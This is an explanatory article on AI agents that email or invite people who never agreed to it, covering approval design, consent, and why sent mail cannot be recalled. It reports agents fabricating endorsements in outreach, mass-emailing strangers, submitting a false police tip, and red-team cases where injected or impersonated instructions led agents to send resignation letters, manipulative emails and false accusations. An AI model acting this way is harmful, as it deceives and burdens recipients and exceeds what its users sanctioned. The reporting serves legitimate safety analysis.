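# Emails and meeting invitations that AI agents send to people who never agreed to them: the costs to recipients and the design of approval

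## What an AI agent does when it sends email or books a meeting

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by using tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a calendar. An ordinary chatbot asked for help with a meeting produces text that the user can paste into an email or discard, while an agent with access to the user's accounts can send the email and put the meeting on other people's calendars. Google offers connections that let agents search a customer's mail, draft messages and schedule meetings, and Microsoft has a similar set in preview.

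A message that an agent sends affects both the person who asked for it and the people who receive it. The person who asked for it can often stop it before it goes out, but the recipients usually don't learn of it until it arrives, when they can only decide how to respond.

### From a goal to a sent message

Suppose a purchasing manager at a small furniture maker wants new packaging and tells an agent to arrange a one-hour video call with suppliers next week. The agent searches the manager's mailbox and the web and picks twelve people at twelve outside firms. Some have dealt with the manager for years, while others have never heard of the manager or the company.

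The agent works in a loop to get from that instruction to twelve inboxes. Its language model receives the goal and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model picks a tool and writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and its arguments, the values for this particular use (such as the addresses, subject line and text). The model has no direct connection to the mail system, so ordinary software passes the call to the email or calendar service, which carries it out and returns a result for the model to read. The model then writes another call or stops. Searching the mailbox takes one call, and opening an old thread takes another. Few of these calls are irreversible, but sending the invitation is.

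A person can step in between the call and its execution. An approval rule determines which calls run immediately and which ones wait. When a call has to wait, the agent has reached an approval gate and must stop until somebody agrees. If that person refuses, nothing is sent, and the model can propose something else.

The product's developer decides how often an agent needs approval before it acts. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a widely used standard for connecting language models to outside services, recommends that a human always be able to deny a tool call and that the software show the user the call's inputs before making it. But the standard does not require any particular way of involving the user, so a developer can follow it and still let some calls run unseen. Whether the purchasing manager reads the invitation before the suppliers do depends on the product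 and its settings.

When a program sends mail through Microsoft's service, Microsoft returns an empty response body and a code meaning that it has accepted the request. Microsoft warns that the code does not mean processing has finished. An agent would get the same code whether it wrote to the right supplier, the wrong one, or somebody who never wanted to hear from the furniture maker.

### What the calls contain

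To send an email with the tool described in Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)*, an agent needs to supply only a subject, a list of recipients and a body. It can also copy in other people, either visibly or by blind copy, which hides their addresses from the other recipients. The message goes out "as the signed-in user", so if an agent wrote to a supplier for a manager, the supplier would see the manager's name on the email even if the manager had written none of it.

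Some calls contain less than that. Microsoft's tool for replying to everyone on a thread requires only the identifier of the message to answer, because the addresses come from the thread. Its tool for sending an existing draft takes only the draft's identifier. Someone who saw only one of those calls could not tell what was about to be sent or to whom.

A calendar call has more fields and more defaults. According to Google's *MCP Tools Reference*, the tool for creating an event requires only a title, a start time and an end time. Optional fields include the list of attendees, a description, a location, guest permissions, and whether Google should email the guests. If the agent leaves that last field unset, Google notifies all attendees. By contrast, the older programming interface for the same calendar sends no notifications by default, according to Google's *Events* reference, though Google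 warns that some emails may still go out.

The programming interface also lets guests see one another by default, unless the calling program turns this off. If the same default applies to the agent's invitation, twelve competing packaging firms find out who else the furniture maker is talking to, and each person's address goes to eleven strangers. The manager who asked for the meeting may never have thought about the guest list.

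Google's tools for agents treat emails and meeting invitations differently. As of June 2026, Google's *MCP Reference* for Gmail listed a tool that creates drafts but none that sends them, so a person has to open the draft and press send. The calendar tool creates the event and, by default, notifies the guests in one step. Google's servers do prompt for human confirmation of calls that Google considers sensitive, which may well include invitations to outsiders. Like an email, an invitation puts text that the agent wrote in the recipient's inbox, and it is also a request for their time.

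The services require a valid address, but none of these calls has a field for whether the recipient knows the sender or has agreed to hear from them.

### Who takes part in the approval

Four roles come up in any such message.

The *sender* is the person or organisation the agent writes or books for, here the purchasing manager and, through the manager, the furniture maker. The *operator* is the organisation that runs the agent or offers it as a product. It could be a software company, or the furniture maker if its own IT staff set the agent up. The *approver* is the person who allows or refuses an action before it happens. This is usually the sender, and here the confirmation box appears on the manager's screen. The *recipients* are the people whose inboxes, calendars and time the action affects, here the twelve people at the suppliers.

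The operator chooses which tools the agent has and which calls need approval, and the sender gives that approval. The recipients have no part in the process, even under a stricter rule. If the operator required approval for every email, the manager would have more emails to confirm, but the suppliers would still have no say in whether they receive them.

The vocabulary of these products can obscure whose consent has been given. Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)* explains that an administrator grants an agent its permissions and that the agent gets access to the tools "only after this consent". This consent comes from the organisation that deploys the agent. It covers what the agent may do with the furniture maker's accounts, which the furniture maker is entitled to decide, but it does not mean that the suppliers have agreed to receive the agent's emails or invitations.

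The manager's colleagues can also be recipients. A colleague who finds an unexpected meeting on their calendar had no more say in the invitation than a supplier did.

### Which actions reach other people, and which the sender can undo

An agent's actions can be sorted here by whether the sender can fully undo them and whether their effects reach other people and their systems, outside the sender's control. *Insuring Every Action* (2026), a proposal for pricing the risk of agents' actions, uses nearly the same two criteria: whether the change is reversible, and whether the action binds a third party outside the system's control. Its first example of such a third party is an email recipient.

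| | Internal: effects stay within the sender's control | External: effects reach other people or their systems |
|---|---|---|
| **Reversible** | Moving a file to another folder, then moving it back | Giving a supplier access to a shared document without notifying anyone, then withdrawing access before anybody opens it |
| **Irreversible** | Deleting the only copy of the sender's own files | Emailing one supplier's confidential prices to a competitor |

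Few actions fit the top right cell, so its example is a bit contrived. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the person undoing the action must be able to restore that state without help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. A careful operator can arrange the first two in advance, but the sender can't control the third. The shared document in the example is recoverable only until a supplier opens it, and the sender may not know when that happens.

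Waghmare and Sufi accordingly put the intended delivery of content to outsiders in the least recoverable of their five classes, even if the sender can still delete the stored message. Other classifications are less strict. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) treats a draft as fully reversible and a note in an internal record as reversible, but rates communication with customers and third parties "hard to reverse", one step below "irreversible", which it reserves for actions like releasing a payment. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes actions that an agent can reverse from those it can only compensate for, and lists a follow-up correction as the compensation for a sent email. The disagreement is mostly over labels. A correction leaves the first email in the inbox and gives the recipient a second one to read, so a sent email is irreversible under the definition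 used in the table.

The same tool can belong in different cells depending on its arguments. An event with no attendees blocks an hour on the manager's own calendar, and deleting it restores the calendar. If the event has twelve addresses, the same tool sends invitations to twelve firms. Google publishes risk hints for its tools, and it marks the one that creates events as neither destructive nor "open world" (its term for tools that can deal with outside entities), which suits an event with no attendees much better than one with twelve.

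The two irreversible cells differ in who is harmed. If the agent deletes the manager's files, the loss falls on the person who chose to use the agent, gave it access and could have refused to approve the deletion. If it emails a supplier's confidential prices to a competitor, the manager is embarrassed, but the supplier, who was never asked, may lose business. This difference usually holds, though a deleted file may also contain a colleague's work.

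Users seem to want an agent to check with them before sending email more than before doing other tasks. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an open-source agent, for five everyday tasks. One was to draft and send an email to a professor, and the agent sent it without showing it to them first. On a five-point scale, the students rated how much they wanted the agent to ask before acting at an average of 4.65 for that task, compared with 2.40 to 2.85 for the other four. They also trusted the agent least on the email task, at 3.10. All 20 complained that it had sent the message without asking, though most thought the email itself was adequate or good. One student admitted telling the agent to send it but still thought it should have stopped for a review.

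High stakes alone do not explain the result. Demand for approval was weakest for the task that the researchers rated highest in stakes, identifying the right version of an assignment to hand in. In that task the agent only named a file, and the student could check it before doing anything. Pochampally and colleagues caution that the two tasks differ in several ways, so the study cannot separate the effect of irreversibility from that of reaching an outsider. The students also used a test account and answered only as senders, and the researchers did not ask professors how they felt about getting the email. The study is decent evidence that senders want to check what goes out in their name, but it does not show that they want to protect the recipient.

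### Whether the recipient agreed

Most email is external and irreversible, but people are glad to get much of it. The important question for recipients is whether they agreed to the contact. There are three possibilities, and the twelve suppliers cover all of them.

Two of the twelve had written to the manager the month before, asking to be included in any discussion of new packaging. They gave *consent in advance*, meaning they knew roughly what was coming and from whom, and agreed to it. Their request to join a call about packaging doesn't cover a weekly newsletter, and someone who agreed in spring can change their mind by autumn.

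Six more already sell to the furniture maker. None of them asked for this meeting, but suppliers expect to hear from their customers and would probably be annoyed to be left out. Their consent is *implied by an existing relationship*. This kind of consent is the hardest to judge because nobody wrote down how far it goes. It plainly covers a question about a late delivery and probably covers an invitation to discuss new business, but the manager and the supplier might disagree about whether it covers a run of automated reminders to people who have not replied.

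The agent found the remaining four suppliers in an online trade directory. They have *not consented*. They never gave the manager their addresses, and a directory listing shows only that a firm is open to some kinds of enquiry. The programmer Rob Pike similarly received an email at Christmas 2025 from an AI agent he had never dealt with. One or two of the four suppliers may be delighted, since a new customer is worth an hour of their time. The others will have to work out who the furniture maker is, whether the invitation is genuine, and whether to answer it.

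An experienced assistant would probably book the first two, write a short note to the six, and send the four a polite enquiry before proposing a time. The agent could do the same, because it has already searched the mailbox containing the old emails that show who belongs in which group. But the quickest way to finish the task is to create one event in a single call, with all twelve addresses in one list and one confirmation box for the manager to click.

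## How agents came to contact people who had not agreed to it

The purchasing manager gets a confirmation box to click, but in many of the cases that recipients and companies have reported since 2025, the agent chose the recipient on its own and nobody read the message before it was sent.

The cases have four main causes. Some people gave an agent an open goal and let it write to anyone. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran a test with a list of prohibitions that didn't cover web forms. In other cases, an agent misinterpreted its user's instruction or acted on misleading text it found while working.

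Nobody knows how often this happens. The cases became public because the recipient was a journalist or an academic with an audience, because a user complained, or because the people running the agent published their own findings. People who delete such an email or enjoy it have little reason to write about it. Calculating a rate would also require a count of all the messages agents send, and none of these accounts includes one.

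### Open goals with no approval of single messages

AI Village is a public experiment that Sage, an American non-profit, has run since April 2025. Sage puts several AI agents in a group chat, gives each one a computer and a Google account, and sets them a goal that changes from time to time. The agents decide the rest. In 2025, they sent emails by opening Gmail in a browser and clicking the send button, without needing approval.

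One goal that autumn was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 built an online tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and it and three other Claude agents began emailing charities to promote it. They also wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts while pursuing another goal, making a popular daily puzzle game. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, which the project published in November 2025, puts the total at about 300 attempted emails in two weeks. Only a few dozen reached a person, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Nobody should count on that mistake to protect recipients.

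Most of the emails also contained false statements. Heifer International was the only charity to answer the poverty campaign, and two of its staff turned the tool down in separate replies. The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The agents then exaggerated this claim over dozens of emails. In one, an agent told GiveDirectly, another charity, that Heifer had tested how fast the tool loaded, when another agent in the Village had run that test. In another, an agent wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. The Opus 4.1 agent wrote that Heifer was using the tool around the world, although the agent's own notes recorded the rejection.

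Heifer had never asked for the email, but its staff spent time writing two polite refusals. The agents then used Heifer's name to recommend the tool to other charities, which could not easily find out that the endorsement was false without contacting Heifer.

In their emails about the puzzle game, the agents similarly invented testimonials, user numbers and teachers who used the game in class. Tekofsky observes that most of the agents started out accurate and took five to ten emails to drift from the facts. Someone who checks only an agent's first few emails may therefore see its most accurate ones and miss the later errors.

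Models with the same access behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven emails, all accurate by Tekofsky's account, and GPT-5 sent seven that included some made-up endorsements. OpenAI's o3 sent no outreach emails. The amount of unwanted contact therefore depended partly on which model was running, which recipients could neither see nor influence.

#### The Christmas emails

On 25 December 2025, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 had the goal of doing random acts of kindness. It chose to thank well-known programmers, and Rob Pike, who helped create the programming language Go, was third on its list. The software developer Simon Willison, in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”* (2025), pieced together what happened from the public logs of the project that ran the agent.

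The agent had already emailed Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, two other designers of programming languages. It found Pike's address in the public record of a change to Go's code. It worked in short sessions, so it entered the address in one, the subject line in the next and six paragraphs of thanks in a third, and sent the email in a fourth. This took about six minutes. The agent then confirmed that its sent folder had gone from 58 messages to 59, recorded the act of kindness as complete, and started looking for a fourth person to thank.

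The log shows that the agent took some care to deliver the email. It checked the address, checked that the message had been sent, and kept track of its remaining tasks. But it never raised the question of whether Pike would want the email, and its goal gave it no reason to.

Pike wrote that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry. The email included a notice that AI Village publishes conversations with its agents online by default, so even a reply complaining about the experiment would have contributed to it.

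An agent running on GPT-5.2 emailed the team at The Carpentries, a non-profit that teaches computing skills, to thank them. It put "no reply needed" in the subject line, but someone still had to open the message to find out what it was.

Willison thinks AI Village drew the wrong lesson from its earlier emails. Tekofsky's account focuses on the false statements in them, but Willison regards mistakes as inevitable and objects that the agents were writing to strangers without human review. He thinks taking up a stranger's time "needs to remain a uniquely human decision", so by his argument even an accurate, well-written email from an agent is unacceptable if no person decided it was worth the recipient's attention. He also disliked the choice to sign the emails "Claude Opus 4.5", which led some people to blame Anthropic for an experiment it had nothing to do with.

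Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, replied that the agents had not emailed many people until recently, so the team had not thought much about the question. The team had given the agents email accounts to see how well they could do real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He said that the team had now told the agents, both in their prompt and in a message, not to send unsolicited email, and probably should have done so during the poverty goal. He still thought that the emails had wasted very little of anybody's time. The team changed its mind because Pike and others had reacted more negatively than it would have predicted.

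That last admission suggests that human review alone may not be enough. If the organisers underestimated how much people would mind, they might well have approved the email to Pike had a confirmation box appeared. Human spammers also choose to contact strangers all the time. Willison wants the decision to rest on human judgement about the recipient, which a confirmation box can't guarantee.

The instruction that AI Village added is weaker than an approval gate, because an agent that disregarded it could still send an email. Willison at first thought that switching off the agents' email accounts would have been better. He then realised that an agent with free use of a computer and a browser could open a webmail account elsewhere, so an instruction was necessary anyway. Binksmith reported that the agents were complying so far, but he wrote this just after the change.

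#### The email to Henry Shevlin

Two months later a Cambridge philosopher, Henry Shevlin, received an email about a paper he had just published on whether AI models could detect their own lack of consciousness. In the second paragraph, the sender disclosed that it was an autonomous agent running on Claude Sonnet. Fast Company's *What happens when an AI agent decides to email you* traces the email to Alexander Yue, a Stanford student who had built the agent in 306 lines of code. Yue gave it a memory, access to the web and a limited budget, and told it to decide for itself what to do. It read philosophy papers and emailed Shevlin as well as two researchers, one at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind.

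Yue approved the experiment but did not choose any of the three recipients. Shevlin wrote back, but the agent could not read his reply, perhaps because of an error. The other two researchers never answered. Yue took most of a month to come forward as the person responsible. Meanwhile, Shevlin had posted about the email on social media, and the post led more agents to write to him with follow-up questions.

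Shevlin was surprised but not angry, and he found the email quite sophisticated. Unlike Pike's, his reaction shows that a person can value an email from an agent they never agreed to hear from. But he also expects everyone to get long, personalised correspondence from agents soon, and says he may need his own agent to filter it.

#### The iLands agents

In September 2026, people were using a company called iLands to create AI agents, and the company supplied what the agents needed to work online. *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026) describes how these agents wrote to journalists, lawyers, academics and others, offering to do small jobs for money. The earnings could pay for the computing that kept the agents running.

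One recipient was the writer Ernie Smith, who describes the emails in Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026). An agent named Leo Ashford told him that his website's error page repeated a myth about the origin of the "404" code, then offered to do research for him. Smith received more than a dozen such messages in three days, most offering to do his research for about $25. He does that kind of research for a living as a freelancer, so the agents were competing with him for work.

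Other messages had little to do with the recipient. One agent wrote to Koebler's newsroom about small errors it had found in out-of-print maps, and another offered to describe street-view images for a fee. A third complained that a stranger had cold-emailed it demanding unpaid work. Three more messages arrived in the few hours the newsroom spent writing the article.

Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies the possible consciousness and welfare of AI systems, estimated that he had received about 40 emails in a week, some within half an hour of each other. Nearly all opened with his research, and most then asked for money, as a donation or payment for work. An agent that needs funds and searches for people who might care about agents will find Sebo quickly, and so will other agents with similar models and needs.

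Each of those emails, read alone, looks like an ordinary, slightly odd pitch. The harm came from the total, which Sebo was best placed to notice. Even if each user had approved their own agent's email, they would have seen one message to a relevant academic and no sign of the other 39. A limit on emails per recipient could have caught this, while a limit on emails per agent might have let them all through.

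The company's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo. He said that a review had found no instruction from the platform and no "human orchestration" behind the emails, but he acknowledged that the burden on recipients was just as real. The review's finding is less reassuring than it may sound, because it means that 40 requests reached one man without any person deciding to send them. The platform had still created the conditions for this by giving agents a way to send email and a reason to ask strangers for money.

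iLands then added an unsubscribe link, and Koebler confirmed that recipients could use it to refuse all email from the platform. Tang said that the company was still reviewing rate limits, controls to stop contact, and ways to keep several agents from writing to the same person. AI Village had told its agents not to write to strangers in the first place. The iLands link, which resembles what spam law in many countries already requires of commercial email, comes into play only after at least one message has arrived, and the recipient has to do the work of refusing.

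### A rule with a gap

Agents can contact people through web forms as well as by email. On 18 July 2026 an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 used one to send the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved killing.

An AI agent sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, which nobody had asked it to do. The agent was part of an automated test at Anthropic. Its job, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026), was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of those pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the police collect information from the public. Anthropic had forbidden the agent to sign in anywhere, open accounts, buy things, give out personal details or send anything that could do damage. But Anthropic said the instructions "did not rule out form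 submissions", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

The agent wrote that it might have information about the case. It claimed to remember someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page did not describe a suspect. It invited the police to get in touch but left the name and contact fields blank.

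Anthropic's list covered the obvious ways to do damage on a website, but not sending false information to people who might act on it. A tip takes no money, exposes no personal data and deletes nothing, so an agent could submit one without clearly breaking any of the rules. The danger was that a detective might act on it. No person was there to approve the submission and notice that the list didn't cover this risk.

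Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, ten weeks after the agent sent it. The company told the police on 7 October and met them the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) also gives 7 October, citing the police. A note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October as the day it shared the finding, which may refer to the meeting. The company published the report on 9 October.

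The police had the tip in their website's records all along but did not know about it. It was listed as spam and never reached the centre that vets incoming tips. The department called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". It added that its own safeguards had limited the impact, but that it was no less serious for an AI system to present invented information as a witness's.

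Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and the other incidents the company disclosed had "minimal real-world impact". It also says that the agent was probably just producing example content and wasn't trying to mislead anyone. Both statements may well be true, but the tip did little harm because the recipient's side screened it out. Nothing on Anthropic's side had stopped it, and a detective who read it would have had no way to tell whether it was example content or a real tip from a nervous witness.

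Anthropic shut down the testing process that had produced the tip and added a validation step for future tests. It also turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. The company says it has built tools that, in its tests, blocked every case in the report, and that it is changing how it trains its models.

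Closing the gap in the instructions might not have been enough. Fortune mentions a separate incident in which an Anthropic model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. When an agent doesn't stop where it should, a better-worded rule may do little, and something outside the model has to block the submission.

### Instructions that the agent took differently

In July 2026 a ChatGPT user reported that the agent had written to three lawyers in one thread, which was not what the user had meant. Unlike Pike or Sebo, the lawyers were people the user had some reason to contact, but the shared thread was a problem. People in a thread can normally see one another's names and addresses, so each lawyer could learn that the user had approached the others, and perhaps read information meant for only one of them.

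Ordinary requests often don't specify whether to contact people separately or together. An agent asked to write to three people could send three separate emails or one email addressed to all three. The single email takes fewer steps, as did the single invitation to the purchasing manager's twelve suppliers.

In September 2026, Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reported one user's more serious claim that ChatGPT had used their Gmail account to email the FBI without permission. The allegation could describe an agent that acted without any request, followed a vague instruction, or used a permission the user had forgotten granting. These cases would call for different remedies.

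A laboratory study provides a better-documented example of an agent doing something that the wording of its instructions allowed. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave several agents their own email accounts, a chat server and wide control over the virtual machines they ran on. The agents used OpenClaw, the same open-source software used in the student study by Pochampally and colleagues. Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

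One early instruction was to check the inbox and respond when appropriate. The agent answered the same emails each time it checked, because nobody had specified when the task was finished. The researchers first told it to work out its own way of tracking what it had answered, then restricted it to unread messages. These revisions took several days, during which the agent's correspondents received duplicate replies.

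The researchers also gave the agents the names of colleagues in the lab and told them to send each a greeting, but the agents had to find the addresses themselves. When one failed to find the right address, a researcher noticed and redirected it over the chat server. That kind of help is available when the recipients are colleagues and researchers are watching, but an agent writing to a stranger is unlikely to get it.

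These agents showed very little of the initiative that led agents in the other cases to send so many emails. They could schedule their own work but rarely did. They tended to ask their owners for detailed instructions, and one did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. Access to email alone does not make an agent write to strangers. The agents in AI Village and on iLands also had a goal that sending more emails seemed to serve.

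### Text that misled the agent

Some of what an agent reads while it works may come from people who want to misuse it. In a test that OpenAI described in December 2025, an agent read a malicious email in a user's inbox and sent the user's boss a resignation letter that the user had never asked for.

In one of several such tests by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded an agent to keep a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could edit, and later added new rules. The agent refused to follow them about half the time, but the researcher reworded the rules after each refusal until it complied. Among other things, the agent sent another agent manipulative emails intended to make that agent shut down.

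In another test, a researcher posed as an agent's owner, told it that a named person was threatening the owner and others, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. The agent emailed its full mailing list and some people beyond it. It also tried to post the warning on a social network for AI agents, but an unrelated suspension stopped it. The message was in a sense approved, because the agent had an explicit order from someone it mistook for its owner. It did not check whether the accusation was true.

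The same agent had earlier refused to send an email with a forged sender's address, calling forgery unethical and often illegal, and it kept refusing despite several attempts to persuade it. It recognised a familiar kind of email abuse when someone asked for it outright, but it spread a false accusation when the request looked like an emergency.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, ignored OpenClaw's own security advice, and say they did not try to estimate how often such failures occur. Their tests show that an agent can be turned against its contacts, but not how likely this is with a carefully configured product. Recipients of the false warning were at least well placed to question it. Several contacted the researcher within minutes, whereas Shevlin waited most of a month to learn who was behind his email.

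## Why a sent email or meeting invitation cannot be fully undone

The agent that spread the false accusation could have emailed everybody again to withdraw it, but it could not have removed the first email from their inboxes, because email has no general command for that. Some products have an undo or recall button, and calendars have a cancellation message, but each does less than its name suggests.

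### How an email leaves the sender's control

When the furniture maker's agent sends an email, the text first goes to the furniture maker's own email provider. The provider's server then has to pass it to the supplier's server. Mail servers do this with the Simple Mail Transfer Protocol (SMTP), a small set of commands and numbered replies. Klensin (2008), in *Simple Mail Transfer Protocol*, sets out the exchange in three steps:

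1. The sending server gives the sender's address in a MAIL command, and the receiving server replies with code 250, meaning OK.
2. The sending server names each recipient in a separate RCPT command. The receiving server can refuse an address at this point, for example because no such mailbox exists.
3. The sending server issues a DATA command, waits for permission, and transmits the message itself. A line containing only a full stop marks the end. The receiving server stores the message and replies with another 250.

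The sender loses control at that last 250 reply, which Klensin describes as a "formal handoff of responsibility". From then on, the receiving server must either deliver the message or report that it could not. It must not lose the message for a frivolous reason, which includes a later crash. Until the sending server transmits the final full stop, it can still abandon the exchange, and the message is not delivered. Afterwards, it cannot take the message back, because SMTP has no command for deleting a message that another server has accepted.

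The inability to fully undo a sent email also protects recipients. A supplier who receives a written order on Monday needs it to still be in the inbox on Tuesday, even if the customer has had second thoughts.

A message may pass through several servers, each handing it to the next. If a receiving server accepts the message but its final confirmation (reply code 250) is lost or arrives too late, the sending server may treat the attempt as failed and send the message again, so the recipient gets two copies. Klensin says receiving servers should reply quickly for this reason. Similarly, an agent whose email tool times out can't tell whether the recipient has the message and may send it again.

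### Undo send and recall

Gmail's "Undo Send" button cancels a message before Gmail sends it. Users can choose a cancellation period of 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds, according to Google's *Send or unsend Gmail messages*. Gmail displays "Message sent" during that period, even though it has not yet sent the message. The University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send* warns the university's Gmail users that they cannot get an email back once the period ends.

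The undo feature is a hold window, a delay between the order to send and the actual sending. Cancelling during the delay works whatever mail system the recipients use, because the email hasn't reached any of them yet. But somebody has to cancel before the time runs out. The AI Village agent that wrote to Rob Pike from Gmail's web page presumably had a few seconds to press Undo.

Outlook's recall feature tries to delete a message that has already arrived. The older version depended on the recipient's copy of Outlook for Windows and could remove only unread messages from the inbox. Microsoft's *Cloud-based Message Recall in Exchange Online* (2023) gives the older version's average success rate as 40% in one place and about 50% in another. The replacement deletes the message from the recipient's mailbox on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft puts its success rate at over 90%, apparently based on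 use by its own employees. It can remove messages that the recipient has filed in another folder, and it can remove read messages unless an administrator has turned that option off. If a mailbox is unavailable, it keeps trying for 24 hours.

Those figures are for mail within one organisation, which controls both mailboxes. In 2023 Microsoft ruled out letting outside senders recall messages, citing "privacy and legal reasons". Microsoft's *Introducing cross-tenant message recall in Exchange Online* (2026) then announced in July that a receiving organisation's administrator could let chosen outside organisations recall messages sent to its users. The feature is off by default, and recall attempts from any other outside organisation fail. Microsoft planned to finish releasing it by early September.

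The change does not apply to mail sent to other providers. A company that mistakenly sends confidential information to a Gmail or Proton address still can't recall it, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Cross-Tenant Message Recall and Duplicate DDG Detection Enhance Exchange Online Messaging* (2026).

Six of the twelve suppliers already sell to the furniture maker and might conceivably add it to their lists, if they use Microsoft's service and their administrators have heard of the feature. The four that the agent found in a trade directory have no reason to let an unfamiliar company delete their mail. So recall is least likely to work on people who never agreed to be contacted.

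Even a successful recall can miss copies. Microsoft's *Work with Cloud-based Message Recall* explains that if the recipient forwarded the message, by hand or through an inbox rule, the forwarded copy stays where it is. If the recipient's mailbox is under a legal hold, the recalled message still turns up in legal searches.

A recall can also leave the recipient worse off. When Microsoft launched the new version of its recall feature, it did not tell recipients that a message had been recalled, even if they had already read it. Administrators can now turn on notifications. Without one, a supplier who had read an offer and wanted to check the price could find the email gone and have no record of the offer.

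### From invitation to cancellation

Calendar programs from different companies can exchange invitations because they follow shared standards. The first, iCalendar, defines how to write down an event, including its time, title and guests. *iCalendar Transport-Independent Interoperability Protocol (iTIP)* (Daboo, 2009) defines the messages people exchange about an event. *iCalendar Message-Based Interoperability Protocol (iMIP)* (Melnikov, 2010) specifies how to send those messages in ordinary emails. An invitation sent this way to an outside firm goes through the same SMTP handoff as any other email, and the sender loses control of it at the same point.

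The standards call the person who sets up the meeting the organiser, here the purchasing manager, and the people invited are attendees. Four kinds of message do most of the work:

| Message | Who sends it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Organiser | Invites attendees, or updates or moves an event they already have |
| Reply | Attendee | Accepts or declines, for example |
| Counter-proposal | Attendee | Suggests a change, such as another time |
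| Cancellation | Organiser | Withdraws the event for everyone or for particular attendees |

Each event has a unique identifier and may carry a revision number. If the supplier's calendar doesn't have a request's identifier, it treats the request as a new event. If the calendar already has the identifier and the request carries a higher revision number, the meeting has been rescheduled. Calendars handle corrections better than email does, because the new time replaces the old one. But the supplier still gets another notice, and the first one may still be in the inbox.

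A counter-proposal can also create work for the other attendees. If a supplier asks to start half an hour later and the manager agrees, the manager's software should send a new request to every attendee the change affects, including the other eleven.

A cancellation is also a separate message, so it does not stop the invitation from being delivered. On a slow connection, it can arrive before the invitation. Daboo suggests that calendar software hold a cancellation that has no matching invitation, in case the invitation arrives later.

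#### On the calendar before anyone accepts

A meeting invitation can take up space on someone's calendar before they have answered it. According to Google's *Create events*, a new event appears on the primary Google Calendar of every attendee, though people can restrict this in their own settings. Each attendee's status at that point is normally "needs action", so they have an entry to deal with before they have agreed to anything.

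In a 2009 standard, Daboo warned that if calendar software adds requests automatically, someone could send enough of them to block all of a person's free time. The standard recommends that calendar systems offer controls over who may send requests, and perhaps over how many each source can send. An agent that keeps booking follow-up calls could cause the same problem even if no one intends harm.

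Google's "sendUpdates" setting lets a program email all guests about an event, only those who don't use Google Calendar, or nobody. Whichever option it uses, the event still appears on the Google guests' calendars. If a developer chose "none" to spare people an email, a supplier on Google Calendar would find a meeting there with no message announcing it. Google's *Enum EventsResource.InsertRequest.SendUpdatesEnum* also warns that "none" can keep events from reaching external calendars, or lose them altogether for some users. The manager could then wait on a video call for suppliers who never heard about it.

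#### An invitation is also a message

Guests receive any description, comments and attachments added to an event. Melnikov recommends that the invitation email also include a plain version for people whose software can't read calendar data. A sales pitch in the description field therefore reaches a supplier much as it would in an email. If an operator requires approval for emails but lets an agent create events with guests without it, the agent can still write to strangers.

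Calendar messages can include a "sent-by" field to show that someone acted on the organiser's behalf. The field could help a supplier work out whether a person or an agent sent an invitation, but it contains only an address, and Melnikov notes that the standards provide no way to check that the organiser authorised the sender. The supplier therefore can't tell from the invitation whether the manager named as organiser approved it.

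### The notices from one wrong booking

Suppose the agent books the call with all twelve suppliers for Tuesday, but the manager meant Thursday. The agent moves the call, and then the manager notices that the suppliers, who compete with one another, can see each other's names on the guest list, and cancels it. If every supplier gets a notice at each step, the agent sends 12 invitations, 12 updates and 12 cancellations, or 36 notices in all.

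| Step | Notices to suppliers | Total so far | Possible replies to the manager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong booking | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Correction to Thursday | 12 | 24 | 12 |
| Cancellation | 12 | 36 | 0 |

Three actions by the agent produce 36 notices about a meeting that never takes place. If the suppliers answer both the booking and the correction, they also send up to 24 replies, and somebody checks a calendar for each one. In general, an event with *n* guests, *k* corrections and a final cancellation produces *n* × (*k* + 2) notices. Cancelling immediately instead of sending a correction would have reduced the number of notices to 24, and stopping the invitation before it was sent would have reduced it to zero.

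The cancellation also takes up recipients' attention. A supplier who ignored the first two notices may still have to open the third to learn that nothing more is needed. Not sending it would be worse, because some suppliers would keep the hour free and join an empty call. Daboo therefore requires the organiser to send a cancellation to every affected attendee.

Sending more notices would not undo the disclosure of the guest list. Each of the twelve suppliers has seen the other eleven addresses, so one event caused 132 disclosures. The manager could have prevented them by sending each supplier a separate message that listed only that supplier, a method Daboo describes, but it is too late to do this once the first request has gone out.

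### What deleting the message leaves behind

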